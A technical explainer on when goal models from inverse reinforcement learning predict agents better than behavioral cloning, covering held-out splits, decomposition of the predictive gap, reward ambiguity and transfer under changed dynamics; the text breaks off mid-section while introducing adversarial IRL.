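# How the choice of held-out data decides whether goal models or behavior predictors win

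## Two ways to predict an agent, and what it means to hold data out

Economists, roboticists, psychologists and AI researchers build models to predict the next action of an agent, such as a driver, a shopper, a robot or a piece of software. Most of these models belong to one of two families. A *goal model* assumes that the agent pursues a stated goal or reward, with some error, and predicts the actions that would serve it. A *behavior predictor* assumes no goal and maps situations directly to the actions that tend to follow them. Researchers compare the two on held-out data, which is data not used to train either model. If the behavior predictor predicts better, one possible explanation is that the agent's true goal is missing from the goals the researchers considered. How strongly the result supports that explanation depends a good deal on which data they held out.

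### A commuter whose road closes

A commuter drives from home to the same office every morning, nearly always by the main road. One observer counts how often the commuter turns left, turns right or goes straight on at each junction, and predicts the next turn from those counts. Another observer notes the destination, assumes that the commuter likes quick routes, and uses a map to predict the route. On ordinary mornings the counts are hard to beat because they include habits that no map shows, such as a regular detour past a bakery. If the main road closes, the counts at the last junction before it still favor the closed road, and there are few or no counts for the side streets around it. The second observer can cross the closed road off the map and work out a new route.

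Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, compared a goal model with behavior predictors using GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. In their goal model, every road segment has a cost. When a road becomes congested, its cost rises and alternative routes become more probable, while all other costs stay the same.

The same four researchers set out the mathematics in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). A trajectory, written $\zeta$, is a whole sequence of situations and actions, here a route. Each route has feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and the weights $\theta$ express how much the driver likes or dislikes each feature. The total reward of a route is $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that reward:

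$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If the commuter has three routes with total rewards of −1, −2 and −3, the formula gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the best route closes, the formula gives the other two 73% and 27%, with no new observations needed.

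*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means estimating the reward under which observed behavior would be close to optimal. For the taxi drivers, this meant choosing the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded routes as probable as possible. At that $\theta$, the model's expected feature counts match the observed ones. If a driver covered 136.3 miles of interstate and crossed 12 bridges in a month of trips, the model's expected totals for the same starts and destinations are also 136.3 miles and 12 bridges. The model represents the destination separately, as a state where the trip ends and costs stop, so weights learned from trips to many places also apply to a trip somewhere new.

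The formula contains both a goal and a *planner model*, which describes how the agent turns the goal into actions, including its errors and habits. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate how much the planner model matters with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third. A rival planner model with the same goal applies the exponential rule separately at every junction, so it gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others. On withheld taxi trips, their formula gave the actual routes an average log probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the junction-by-junction rule.

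The *candidate set* is the set of goals an analyst has written down or can express, from which the analyst picks the one that fits best. In the original maximum-entropy paper, it was every possible weighting of 22 feature counts. None of the 22 measures closeness to a bakery, so a driver who cares about bakeries would have a *missing goal*, meaning that the goal producing the behavior is outside the candidate set.

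The standard behavior predictor is *behavioral cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. The training data are pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent took there, and the model $\pi_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns to give those actions high probability. In the notation of Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, slightly adapted, it minimizes

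$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)$$

The table of turns is the simplest model of this kind. A neural network trained on the same pairs can also interpolate between similar situations, but it does not use a map to plan.

### Log loss and the predictive gap

The quantity in that last formula is the *log loss*, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. A lower score is better. A model that gave 80% to the turn the driver took scores 0.22 on that turn, and a model that gave it 10% scores 2.30. A probability of zero gives an infinite loss, so a goal model that allows for no errors has an infinite loss at the first detour. Chen, Monfort and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* that maximum-entropy IRL also minimizes log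 loss. This makes log loss a fair measure for both families.

The *predictive gap* is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{held-out log loss of the best goal model} - \text{held-out log loss of the behavior predictor}$$

where "best" means best-fitting on the training data. A positive gap always means that the behavior predictor wins, and a negative gap that the goal model wins.

Ziebart and colleagues held out 20% of the taxi routes and predicted 55,725 turns. Tables that used the last few road segments reached at best 86.2% accuracy and a log loss of 0.319. The goal model reached 93.2% and 0.201, a log loss gap of −0.118. Part of this gap came from traffic reports and the time of day, which the tables lacked. Without them, the goal model's log loss was 0.240 and the gap shrank to −0.079, which still clearly favors the goal model.

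So a goal model can win even on ordinary held-out trips by the same drivers, in this case because the data were sparse. Taxi trips have many different destinations, and a table needs examples of each combination it distinguishes. When the researchers added the destination to the table, dividing the map into ever finer cells, accuracy fell from 85.8% with one cell to 59.3% with four million. With unlimited data, the extra information could not have reduced accuracy. Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) likewise note in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning* that recent IRL methods can learn effective policies from very few demonstrations, where cloning often fails.

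### Why a positive gap looks like an alarm

An analyst who ranks candidate goals will always find a best one, even when all of them are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, raised this problem for robots that learn from people. Standard methods, they argue, look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether the candidates include it. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table, so the push looks unlikely under all of them. Their robot estimates a number β for how closely the person's actions follow each objective, from 0 for random behavior to infinity for perfect optimization. A low β for every objective suggests that none of them is correct.

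Low probability on its own is a weak warning, though, because some behavior is simply hard to predict. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may take a missing objective for slight noise. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, observe that 55% accuracy would be striking for stock movements and very poor for the movement of the Earth. Their remedy is to compare a theory with a lookup table which, given enough data, approaches the best prediction that the recorded features allow. They define a theory's *completeness* as

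$$\frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{table}}}$$

where $E$ is prediction error and the naive rule is something like a random guess. A little algebra turns this into one minus $(E_{\text{theory}} - E_{\text{table}})$ divided by the same denominator, so completeness is a predictive gap on another scale. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people value lotteries, came out 95% complete. The best model of how people imitate random sequences managed 24%. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) keeps this construction and adds a version that penalizes a theory for the whole range of predictions it permits. The predictive gap corresponds to the older version, which scores only the best-fitting member.

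In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used such a gap to find terms missing from a goal model. They analyzed about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Their goal model added up a utility for each person or animal on a side, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted held-out decisions better than a neural network on small samples, but the network overtook it as the samples grew. The researchers then looked at the dilemmas where the two disagreed, added terms for differences between the groups, such as age and sex, and closed much of the gap. This is about the strongest case for treating a gap as a sign that the goal model is missing something, and even here, which model predicted better depended on the amount of data. *Automated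 scientific minimization of regret* (2025) extends the method by using Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of psychological experiments, as the ready-made predictor.

Statistics has a formal counterpart, a test of a restricted model against a freer one. In *Universal Inference*, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) fit the free model on one half of the data and the restricted model on the other half, then compare their likelihoods on that second half. They reject the restricted model if the free model's likelihood is more than 1/α times as large. If the restricted model is true, this happens with probability at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is a total log-loss advantage of about 3, so with 1,000 independent observations in the second half, an average advantage just above 0.003 is enough.

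Their proof works for any free model fitted before the second half is used. A bad free model therefore can't push the false alarm rate above α, though it may well miss a real fault. The predictive gap lacks this guarantee, because the goal model's weights are estimated from the training data, and it can lose just because that estimate is poor.

Even a valid rejection of the restricted model applies to its goal and planner model together. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard planner models are wrong in most applications, so a positive gap can arise without any missing goal. The system may also have no goal worth attributing to it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare how well a mixture of goals and a mixture of direct input-output rules explain the same trajectory. If the rules explain it better, they take that as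 evidence that the system is a "device" rather than an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "keep the room near the set temperature" and "heat when it is colder than that" are about equally simple.

A goal model can also predict better than a behavior table when its assumed goal is incomplete, so comparing the two can miss the error. In the taxi study, a planner that minimized only travel time predicted 44.0% of routes almost exactly, against 30.1% for the best table. A model with learned costs reached 61.0%, so the drivers evidently cared about more than travel time.

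### How far the held-out data lie from training

The table below orders the usual ways of holding data out by their rough distance from the training data.

| Held-out data | For the commuter |
|---|---|
| Random steps | Single turns, from trips whose other turns are in the training data |
| Whole trajectories | Complete mornings |
| New starts or destinations | A trip to the dentist on the same road network |
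| New layouts | The main road closed, or another town |
| New dynamics | Ice on the road, so that the same actions have other effects |
| New agents | A neighbor who works at the same office |

Random steps and whole trajectories give an *in-distribution split* when the analyst draws them at random from the same source as the training data. Random steps are the easier test because the steps just before and after each held-out step may be in the training set. The other rows are *shifted splits*, which differ from the training data in a way the analyst chose. They are closer to the intended use of goal models. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) explains that people infer a reward instead of just cloning the behavior because they may not know the test environment in advance.

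Distance in the table is a poor guide to difficulty. Toyer and colleagues trained cloning on ten demonstrations per task in a simulated world of colored blocks, then changed one thing at a time. The average score, where 1 is a perfect demonstrator, was 0.64 in the original setup, 0.56 after small nudges to the robot and the objects, and 0.14 after a complete rearrangement. New block shapes lowered the score far less, to 0.52. (These scores measure task success, not log loss.) New agents can also be easy. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the most accurate model picked the right goal from a complete path in 55.6% of cases on the standard test and 56.9% with agents it had never seen.

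What matters more is the kind of change. *Covariate shift* means that the situations change while the agent's response to each situation stays the same: the commuter starts driving to the dentist and meets new junctions, but chooses between roads as before. *Conditional shift* means that the situations stay the same while the responses change. The neighbor, who hates the main road, reaches the same junction and turns the other way. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in a model's average loss accordingly. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for how often situation $x$ occurs in training and in the test, and $L_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $L_{\text{test}}(x)$ for the model's average loss in that situation under the training and test conditions. The average loss then changes by

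$$\sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,L_{\text{train}}(x) \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\,\big(L_{\text{test}}(x) - L_{\text{train}}(x)\big)$$

The first sum comes from covariate shift and the second from conditional shift. Computing either one requires a value of $L_{\text{train}}$ for every test situation, but the data provide no value for a street the commuter never drove. So *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the effect of harder situations only where training and test data overlap.

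Whether a road closure is a covariate shift or a conditional shift can depend on what the analyst records as the situation. If the record includes the state of the roads, the closure is a covariate shift, since the commuter would always have avoided a closed road. If the record is only "at the fourth junction, heading east", the closure is a conditional shift, because the commuter turns differently in the same recorded situation. The goal model's map therefore gives it a richer description of the situation, in addition to its goal, and some of its advantage after a closure may come from that description alone.

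With people, conditional shift is hard to avoid. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined 680 replication studies at 65 sites, where laboratories had followed the same protocols as closely as they could. Differences between sites remained after adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender and education. This conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift on their standardized measures, but too large to ignore. An analyst who tests on new people should expect some conditional shift even after matching them on such traits.

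Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its past behavior alone, assuming that an internal world model guides the agent. An observer who can design the environments can learn more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is a perfect optimizer, generalizes perfectly and is fully observable. It describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for language model agents. Commuters hardly meet them either. For such agents, which of the held-out tests makes the predictive gap informative about the goal?

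## What the gap is made of: theory and a worked example

Some of a model's log loss would remain even if the model were perfect. The agent's behavior varies, so a model that knew the exact probability of every action would still lose something on average. This minimum is the *conditional entropy* of the actions given the situations, written $H(A \mid S)$. If $p$ stands for the agent's true action probabilities and $m$ for a model's, the model's expected log loss on held-out data is

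$$L(m) = H(A \mid S) + \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,m(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the agent's. The entropy is the same for a goal model $g$ and a behavior predictor $b$ tested on the same data, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other:

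$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) - \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$$

### Why the gap cannot be negative with unlimited data

Suppose the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, and the predictor $b$ can represent any action probabilities and has unlimited training data. Then $b$ learns $p$, and its divergence is zero. The gap equals the goal model's divergence, which cannot be negative. The goal model can only tie, and only if it gives exactly the agent's probabilities in every situation.

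Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The best model in a large family never has a higher expected log loss than the best model in a smaller family inside it, and the best of all possible models has an expected log loss equal to the conditional entropy. A goal model is one of those possible models because it also assigns a probability to each action in each situation.

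In this limit, the gap therefore measures all the error in the goal model, including error in its planner model. If the goal is right but the planner model assumes a 10% error rate when the agent's is 5%, the gap is 0.017, and more data will not remove it.

The proof assumes that both models receive the same description of the situation and that the predictor can make full use of it. Xu and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with encryption. An encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, but a model that cannot decrypt it cannot use that information. Similarly, a predictor may receive a road map as input but be unable to work out shortest routes from it, which a planner is designed to do. The goal model could then predict ordinary held-out trips better, however much data the predictor had. The taxi study departed further from the proof's assumptions because its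 tables also had too little data.

### The five parts of the gap

The goal model's error has several possible sources, and so does the predictor's. Let $\hat g$ be the goal model as fitted, and $g^*$ what the same fit would become with unlimited data from the training environment. Let $g_0$ be a model that combines the agent's true goal with the assumed planner model. For the behavior predictor, $\hat b$ and $b^*$ are likewise the fitted version and the version with unlimited training data. With every loss measured on the held-out data,

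$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap} ={}& \big[L(g^*) - L(g_0)\big] && \text{wrong goal}\\
&+ \big[L(g_0) - H(A \mid S)\big] && \text{wrong planner model}\\
&+ \big[L(\hat g) - L(g^*)\big] && \text{goal model's estimation error}\\
&- \big[L(\hat b) - L(b^*)\big] && \text{predictor's sampling error}\\
&- \big[L(b^*) - H(A \mid S)\big] && \text{predictor's extrapolation error}
\end{aligned}
$$

An analyst who looks for a missing goal wants to know the top line, but the test reports only the sum.

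When the true goal is missing, $g^*$ is the best wrong goal. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard result that maximum likelihood in a wrong model converges to the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. This closeness is measured over the situations in the training data, and a different wrong goal may be closest in other situations.

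The wrong-goal term can even be negative. Suppose a commuter wants the fastest route but never thinks of the side streets. Given the true goal, a planner model that omits this blind spot predicts side streets that the commuter never uses. The wrong goal, "likes main roads", predicts better because it compensates for the wrong planner model. Fitting the goal and the planner model together does not solve this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 impossibility result that a learner that infers both from a single stream of behavior, and prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available.

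The sampling error is easier to estimate. For a situation with $K$ possible actions and $n$ observations, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) cites a lower limit of about $(K-1)/2n$ nats on the expected error that any method can guarantee for every possible set of true probabilities. A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. Since $K$ probabilities that add up to one have $K-1$ free parameters, this is a case of the broader rule that fitting $k$ parameters to $n$ observations adds about $k/2n$ nats to the expected error.

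Fitting parameters to finite data adds to the goal model's loss too. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) gives the expected excess loss of maximum likelihood as $d/2n$ for a correct model with $d$ parameters and $n$ samples. For a wrong model, an effective number of parameters replaces $d$, which it can differ from. This number depends on how noisy the data are and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

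A goal model usually has far fewer parameters than a behavior predictor. With 10,000 observations, the error from estimating 22 weights, as in the taxi model, adds about 0.001 nats to the loss, while estimating a table of 1,000 separate probabilities adds about 0.05. On an in-distribution split, the table wins only if the goal model's other errors add more than the difference of 0.049 nats. This would explain why the neural network in the Moral Machine study overtook the goal model only as the sample grew.

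The extrapolation error has no comparable formula. It is zero for a fully flexible predictor on an in-distribution split. Under a shift, it depends on how the predictor responds in situations absent from its training data. Theories of covariate shift often assume a *well-specified* model, meaning that some parameter setting gives the right response in every situation. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) makes this assumption, while *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) also defines the error for misspecified models, relative to the best model in the class. A table with one entry per situation is well specified, but this helps little under a shift because the training data don't determine the entries for new situations.

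### An agent that goes to the red object

The following example is small enough that we can calculate every term. An agent enters rooms that have a red object at one end and a blue object at the other, and goes to the red object 90% of the time. In every training room, red is on the left. The analyst considers two goals, "wants red" and "wants the left end", each with a 10% error rate. The behavior predictor is a table of how often the agent went left in each room. For a room not in the table, it gives left and right a 50% probability each. In the last column below, the behavior predictor is instead a learned rule, "go left, with 10% exceptions", applied to every room.

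| Held-out data | "Wants red" | "Wants the left end" | Table | "Go left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rooms, all 90% left | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Training rooms, half 98% and half 82% left | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.285 | 0.325 |
| New rooms, red on the left | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| New rooms, red on the right | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.693 | 2.083 |

The entries are expected log losses after unlimited visits to the training rooms. A model that assigns 90% probability to an outcome that occurs 90% of the time has an expected loss of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$, which is also the conditional entropy here. A 50/50 guess always has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

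In the training rooms, all the models tie. If the candidate set contained only "wants the left end", the true goal would be missing, but the gap would be zero. More visits to the same rooms would not distinguish the two goals, because they predict the same action in all of them.

In the second row, the average is still 90% but the rooms differ, perhaps because the blue object is closer to the door in some of them and the agent picks it by mistake more often there. The table learns each room's rate and its loss falls to 0.285, while both goal models stay at 0.325. The whole gap of 0.040 comes from the planner model, which assumes one error rate for all rooms. It isn't evidence of a missing goal, since "wants red" is correct and has the same gap.

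This false alarm appears only with a fair amount of data. With two possible actions, each room has one free parameter, and after $n$ visits its sampling error is about $1/(2n)$. That equals 0.040 at $n \approx 12$, so with roughly a dozen or fewer observations per room, the gap turns negative and the goal model wins. This approximation is least accurate when one action is rare. Raw frequencies would do much worse. After 12 visits to a 98% room, there is a 78% chance that the agent has never gone right. The table then gives that action a probability of zero, and the first right turn produces an infinite loss. The usual remedy, which van der Hoeven and colleagues also describe, is to add a small made-up count to every action. In a direct calculation for these rooms, the gap changes sign at about eight visits if the added count is one half, and at about ten if it is one.

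In new rooms with red still on the left, even the wrong goal, "wants the left end," predicts better than the table, with a loss of 0.325 against 0.693. The gap of −0.368 comes entirely from the table's extrapolation error. This result doesn't prove that the agent's goal is the left end, because the test favors any rule that carries over to new rooms and happens to agree with the agent there.

Moving red to the right separates the two goals. "Wants red" still has a loss of 0.325, but "wants the left end" now assigns 10% probability to what the agent does 90% of the time, so its loss is 2.083. If "wants the left end" is the only candidate, the gap against the table is +1.390 and the alarm is correct. In a mixture of new rooms, the wrong goal still beats the table until red is on the right in about 21% of them. A shifted split with only a few such rooms would therefore not reveal that the correct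 goal is missing, unless the analyst scored those rooms separately.

Whether the gap reveals the wrong goal also depends on how cautious the table's predictions are. The "go left" predictor also loses 2.083 in the same rooms, so the gap is zero. In the decomposition, the wrong goal adds 1.758 and the predictor's extrapolation error subtracts 1.758. Comparing the two models with each other cannot show that both are badly wrong. A reference predictor trained on some of the new rooms would show this, because its loss would be about 0.325. A neural network trained on red-left rooms could plausibly behave like either the table or the "go left" predictor, or like "go to red", in which case it would beat the wrong goal by the full 1.758.

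### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The analyst in the example had only two goals to choose from. Allowing every possible reward function removes the risk of a missing goal in the strict sense, but it makes the ambiguity worse.

Suppose that an agent starts in the middle of a room with red on the left and steers either left or right. If the true reward is 2.20 for reaching the red end and zero otherwise, the exponential rule from the taxi study gives red a probability of $e^{2.20}/(e^{2.20}+1) = 0.90$. Another reward function, which assigns 2.20 to steering left and nothing to reaching red, predicts exactly the same behavior. If the controls are then reversed, so that steering left moves the agent to the right, an agent with the true reward will steer right 90% of the time. The second reward function still predicts steering left with probability 0.90, so its expected log loss is 2.083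 nats.

The two reward functions are related by *potential shaping*. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the transformation as

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the potential $\Phi$ assigns any number at all to each state. Along a path, each state's potential comes in with one step and goes out again with the next. What remains is minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there, so the agent's preferences among the paths do not change. In the example, there is no discounting and $\Phi$ is 2.20 at the red end and zero elsewhere. This moves the payment from being at red to steering toward it.

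Problems arise when a learned reward is tied to the action. Under the old dynamics, steering left led to the red end, and the learned reward for steering left includes that end's potential. Under the new dynamics, steering left leads to the blue end, but its learned reward still includes the red end's potential. Fu and colleagues show that a shaped reward can stop producing the right behavior in this way once the dynamics change.

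The ambiguity between red and left is of a different kind, because no potential function turns one goal's reward into the other's. The two goals coincide in training because the agent never meets a room with red on the right. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) identify both sources of ambiguity in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: potential shaping, and changes to the reward in states that the agent cannot reach.

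The *feasible set* contains every reward function that fits the observed behavior under a given planner model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose from this set. Many pick an arbitrary member, others plan for the worst member, and a third group averages over the set using a prior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the obvious prior, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, is biased toward some behaviors before the analyst has seen any data.

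They propose a prior without this bias and calculate the average reward in the feasible set, its *centroid*. For the maximum-entropy planner model it has a remarkably simple form, up to scale and a constant:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the observed agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the room, steering left gets $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ and steering right gets $\ln 0.1 = -2.303$. The difference is 2.20, so the centroid is the reward for steering left over again.

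Suppose the centroid is used as the reward in the maximum-entropy planner model, at the noise level that makes the formula exact. The exponentials of the rewards are then the agent's action probabilities, which add up to one, so the expected future value is zero in every state of any environment with the same states and actions. The model therefore chooses each action with probability $\pi_E(a \mid s)$. This makes it equivalent to behavioral cloning, and the predictive gap between it and a perfect clone is zero under any dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli plan without noise, so their method is not an exact copy, but it too mostly replayed the agent's old actions when they reversed the arrow controls in a simulated grid. Averaging is defensible if the analyst knows nothing beyond the demonstrations, but it does not supply the information that would make a goal model worth having in a new environment.

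In the decomposition, an ambiguous reward counts under "wrong goal", even if the true goal is in the candidate set. A positive gap after a change of dynamics can therefore mean that the true goal was available but the training data did not favor it over the other candidates.

### When a learned reward carries over

Theory guarantees transfer in some cases, the easiest being a new starting state. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward that is right for the training environment is right for any starting state in it, but this isn't guaranteed under new dynamics or a new discount factor. The result assumes that the analyst knows what the agent does in every state, so in practice it covers a new start only as far as the training data cover the states the agent passes through from there.

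Two results about new dynamics seem at first to conflict. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. For the standard planner models, they take all the rewards that fit an agent's behavior under one set of dynamics and measure the distances between them under another. However similar the two sets of dynamics are, this set of rewards has a diameter of 1, the maximum. A small change in the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions affect what happens next. But in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned in one environment does transfer, with limited error, to environments with similar enough dynamics.

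The two results differ in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of the potential, and a large enough potential turns even a tiny change in the dynamics into a large change in reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a bounded set of rewards, and their error bound grows with the square of the set's diameter. The second result is probably more relevant for an analyst with modest, bounded rewards, but the first shows that the data alone do not bound the rewards.

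Restricting the reward to states is one way to get a guarantee for all dynamics. Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the current state, and that the dynamics satisfy a technical condition that lets the analyst separate effects of the current state from effects of the next one. If a learned reward also depends only on the state and produces the agent's behavior in training, then it produces the right behavior under all dynamics. This rules out the reward for steering left. It doesn't determine whether the reward is for red or for left, because both are rewards for states, and the theorem requires the right behavior in every state, including states with red on the right.

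Another way is to watch the agent under different dynamics. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives conditions under which the reward can be identified from several experts who share it but act under different dynamics. The reward is identified up to a constant, which has no effect on behavior. One expert in one environment is not enough in the paper's setting, because some changes to the reward can't be detected there. Each environment leaves a different set of changes undetectable, so observing several environments rules out all but the changes that are undetectable in every one. In the room with reversed controls, the agent would steer right, and the reward for steering left would no longer fit its behavior.

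This identification assumes that the analyst knows each expert's exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-state example showing that it can fail badly otherwise. The agent wants to be in state 1, but its actions have no effect on where it goes next in one training environment and only a very small effect in the other. Its behavior is therefore nearly random in both, and the exact opposite of the true reward fits it almost perfectly, even though the formal condition for identification holds. In a third environment, where the agent's actions determine whether it leaves state 1, the reversed reward makes it leave.

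They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$ between the collections of undetectable reward changes in the two environments. If the demonstrations are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss of reward in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 30 degrees makes the bound nearly four times as large. The constants can be forbidding as well: with the usual form of noise, the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out, these are worst-case conditions that suffice for transfer, and real cases may need less.

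A bound by Villin and colleagues separates what more data can fix from what it cannot. In simplified form, the loss of reward in a new environment is at most

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{number of demonstrations}}\right) + \text{bias}$$

The bias depends on how much the best behavior in the new environment relies on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. It is zero if the training environments together reveal every aspect that this behavior relies on. Otherwise, more demonstrations in the same environments leave it unchanged, just as a million more rooms with red on the left would not help distinguish red from left. In the paper's experiments on randomly generated environments, a reward learned in only one environment did worse than behavioral cloning on unseen dynamics. Its theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,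 which means that the features leave out no goal.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) split the error differently, into error in the reward learned in the source environment and error from limited data on the target environment's dynamics. They find that estimating both together removes the main effect of some of the source errors on the target. To make the problem solvable, they first choose one of the equivalent rewards by fixing its average value in each state, for instance by setting the reward of one standard action to zero. If the agent's true reward violates this *normalization* assumption, predictions for new dynamics can be wrong even with perfect estimates. The method also requires data that cover the situations the agent will reach in the target environment.

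These guarantees are about lost reward, and log loss can behave differently. If two actions are almost equally good, predicting the wrong one loses little reward but possibly adds a lot of log loss. The guarantees also assume a known planner model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for an agent that departs from this model, as do Villin and colleagues, but this adds an error that grows with the departure.

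Skalse and Abate examine how far an agent can depart from the standard planner models before the learned reward ranks policies in the wrong order, even in the training environment. A model of perfect optimization allows no departure, and the two common models of noisy choice allow only a wrong noise level. The requirements are looser if the analyst only needs the learned reward to have the right best policy. One of the noisy models, which makes an action more probable the higher its value, then works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The 98% and 82% rooms are a mild case of this kind, because the agent's error rate varies but red remains its most frequent choice. An agent that usually takes an inferior action out of habit does not meet even this looser requirement. A flexible reward can still fit such an agent well in training by treating the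 habit as something the agent wants, and the mistake may not increase held-out log loss until the environment changes.

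## Reusing a learned reward after the dynamics or layout change

Textbooks still present IRL as the method that carries over to new conditions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as more generalizable than cloning because it tries to identify the key features of a demonstration instead of copying actions. Much of the experimental evidence comes from simulated robots, and most studies follow the same procedure. Researchers learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment, change the environment, and use the learned reward to train a new *policy* there (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). For comparison, they train a policy to imitate the demonstrator in the first environment and run it unchanged in the second. The score is usually the *return*, the total a policy collects of the true reward, which the learner never sees.

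### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues built adversarial IRL, or AIRL, in 2017 to learn rewards free of potential shaping, and transport researchers have since based route-choice models on it. AIRL trains two models against each other. One is a policy $\pi$. The other is a *discriminator* $D$, which looks at a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. It has the form

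$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is a learned function. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the training environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ separates the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
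4. Improve the policy on this reward, and start again.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, their steps can't be told apart, so the discriminator $D$ is one half everywhere. That requires $e^f = \pi$, so the learned reward $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This is the same reward as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, and in a new environment it mostly rewards the demonstrator's old actions.

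AIRL therefore builds $f$ from two separate networks, $g$ and $h$:

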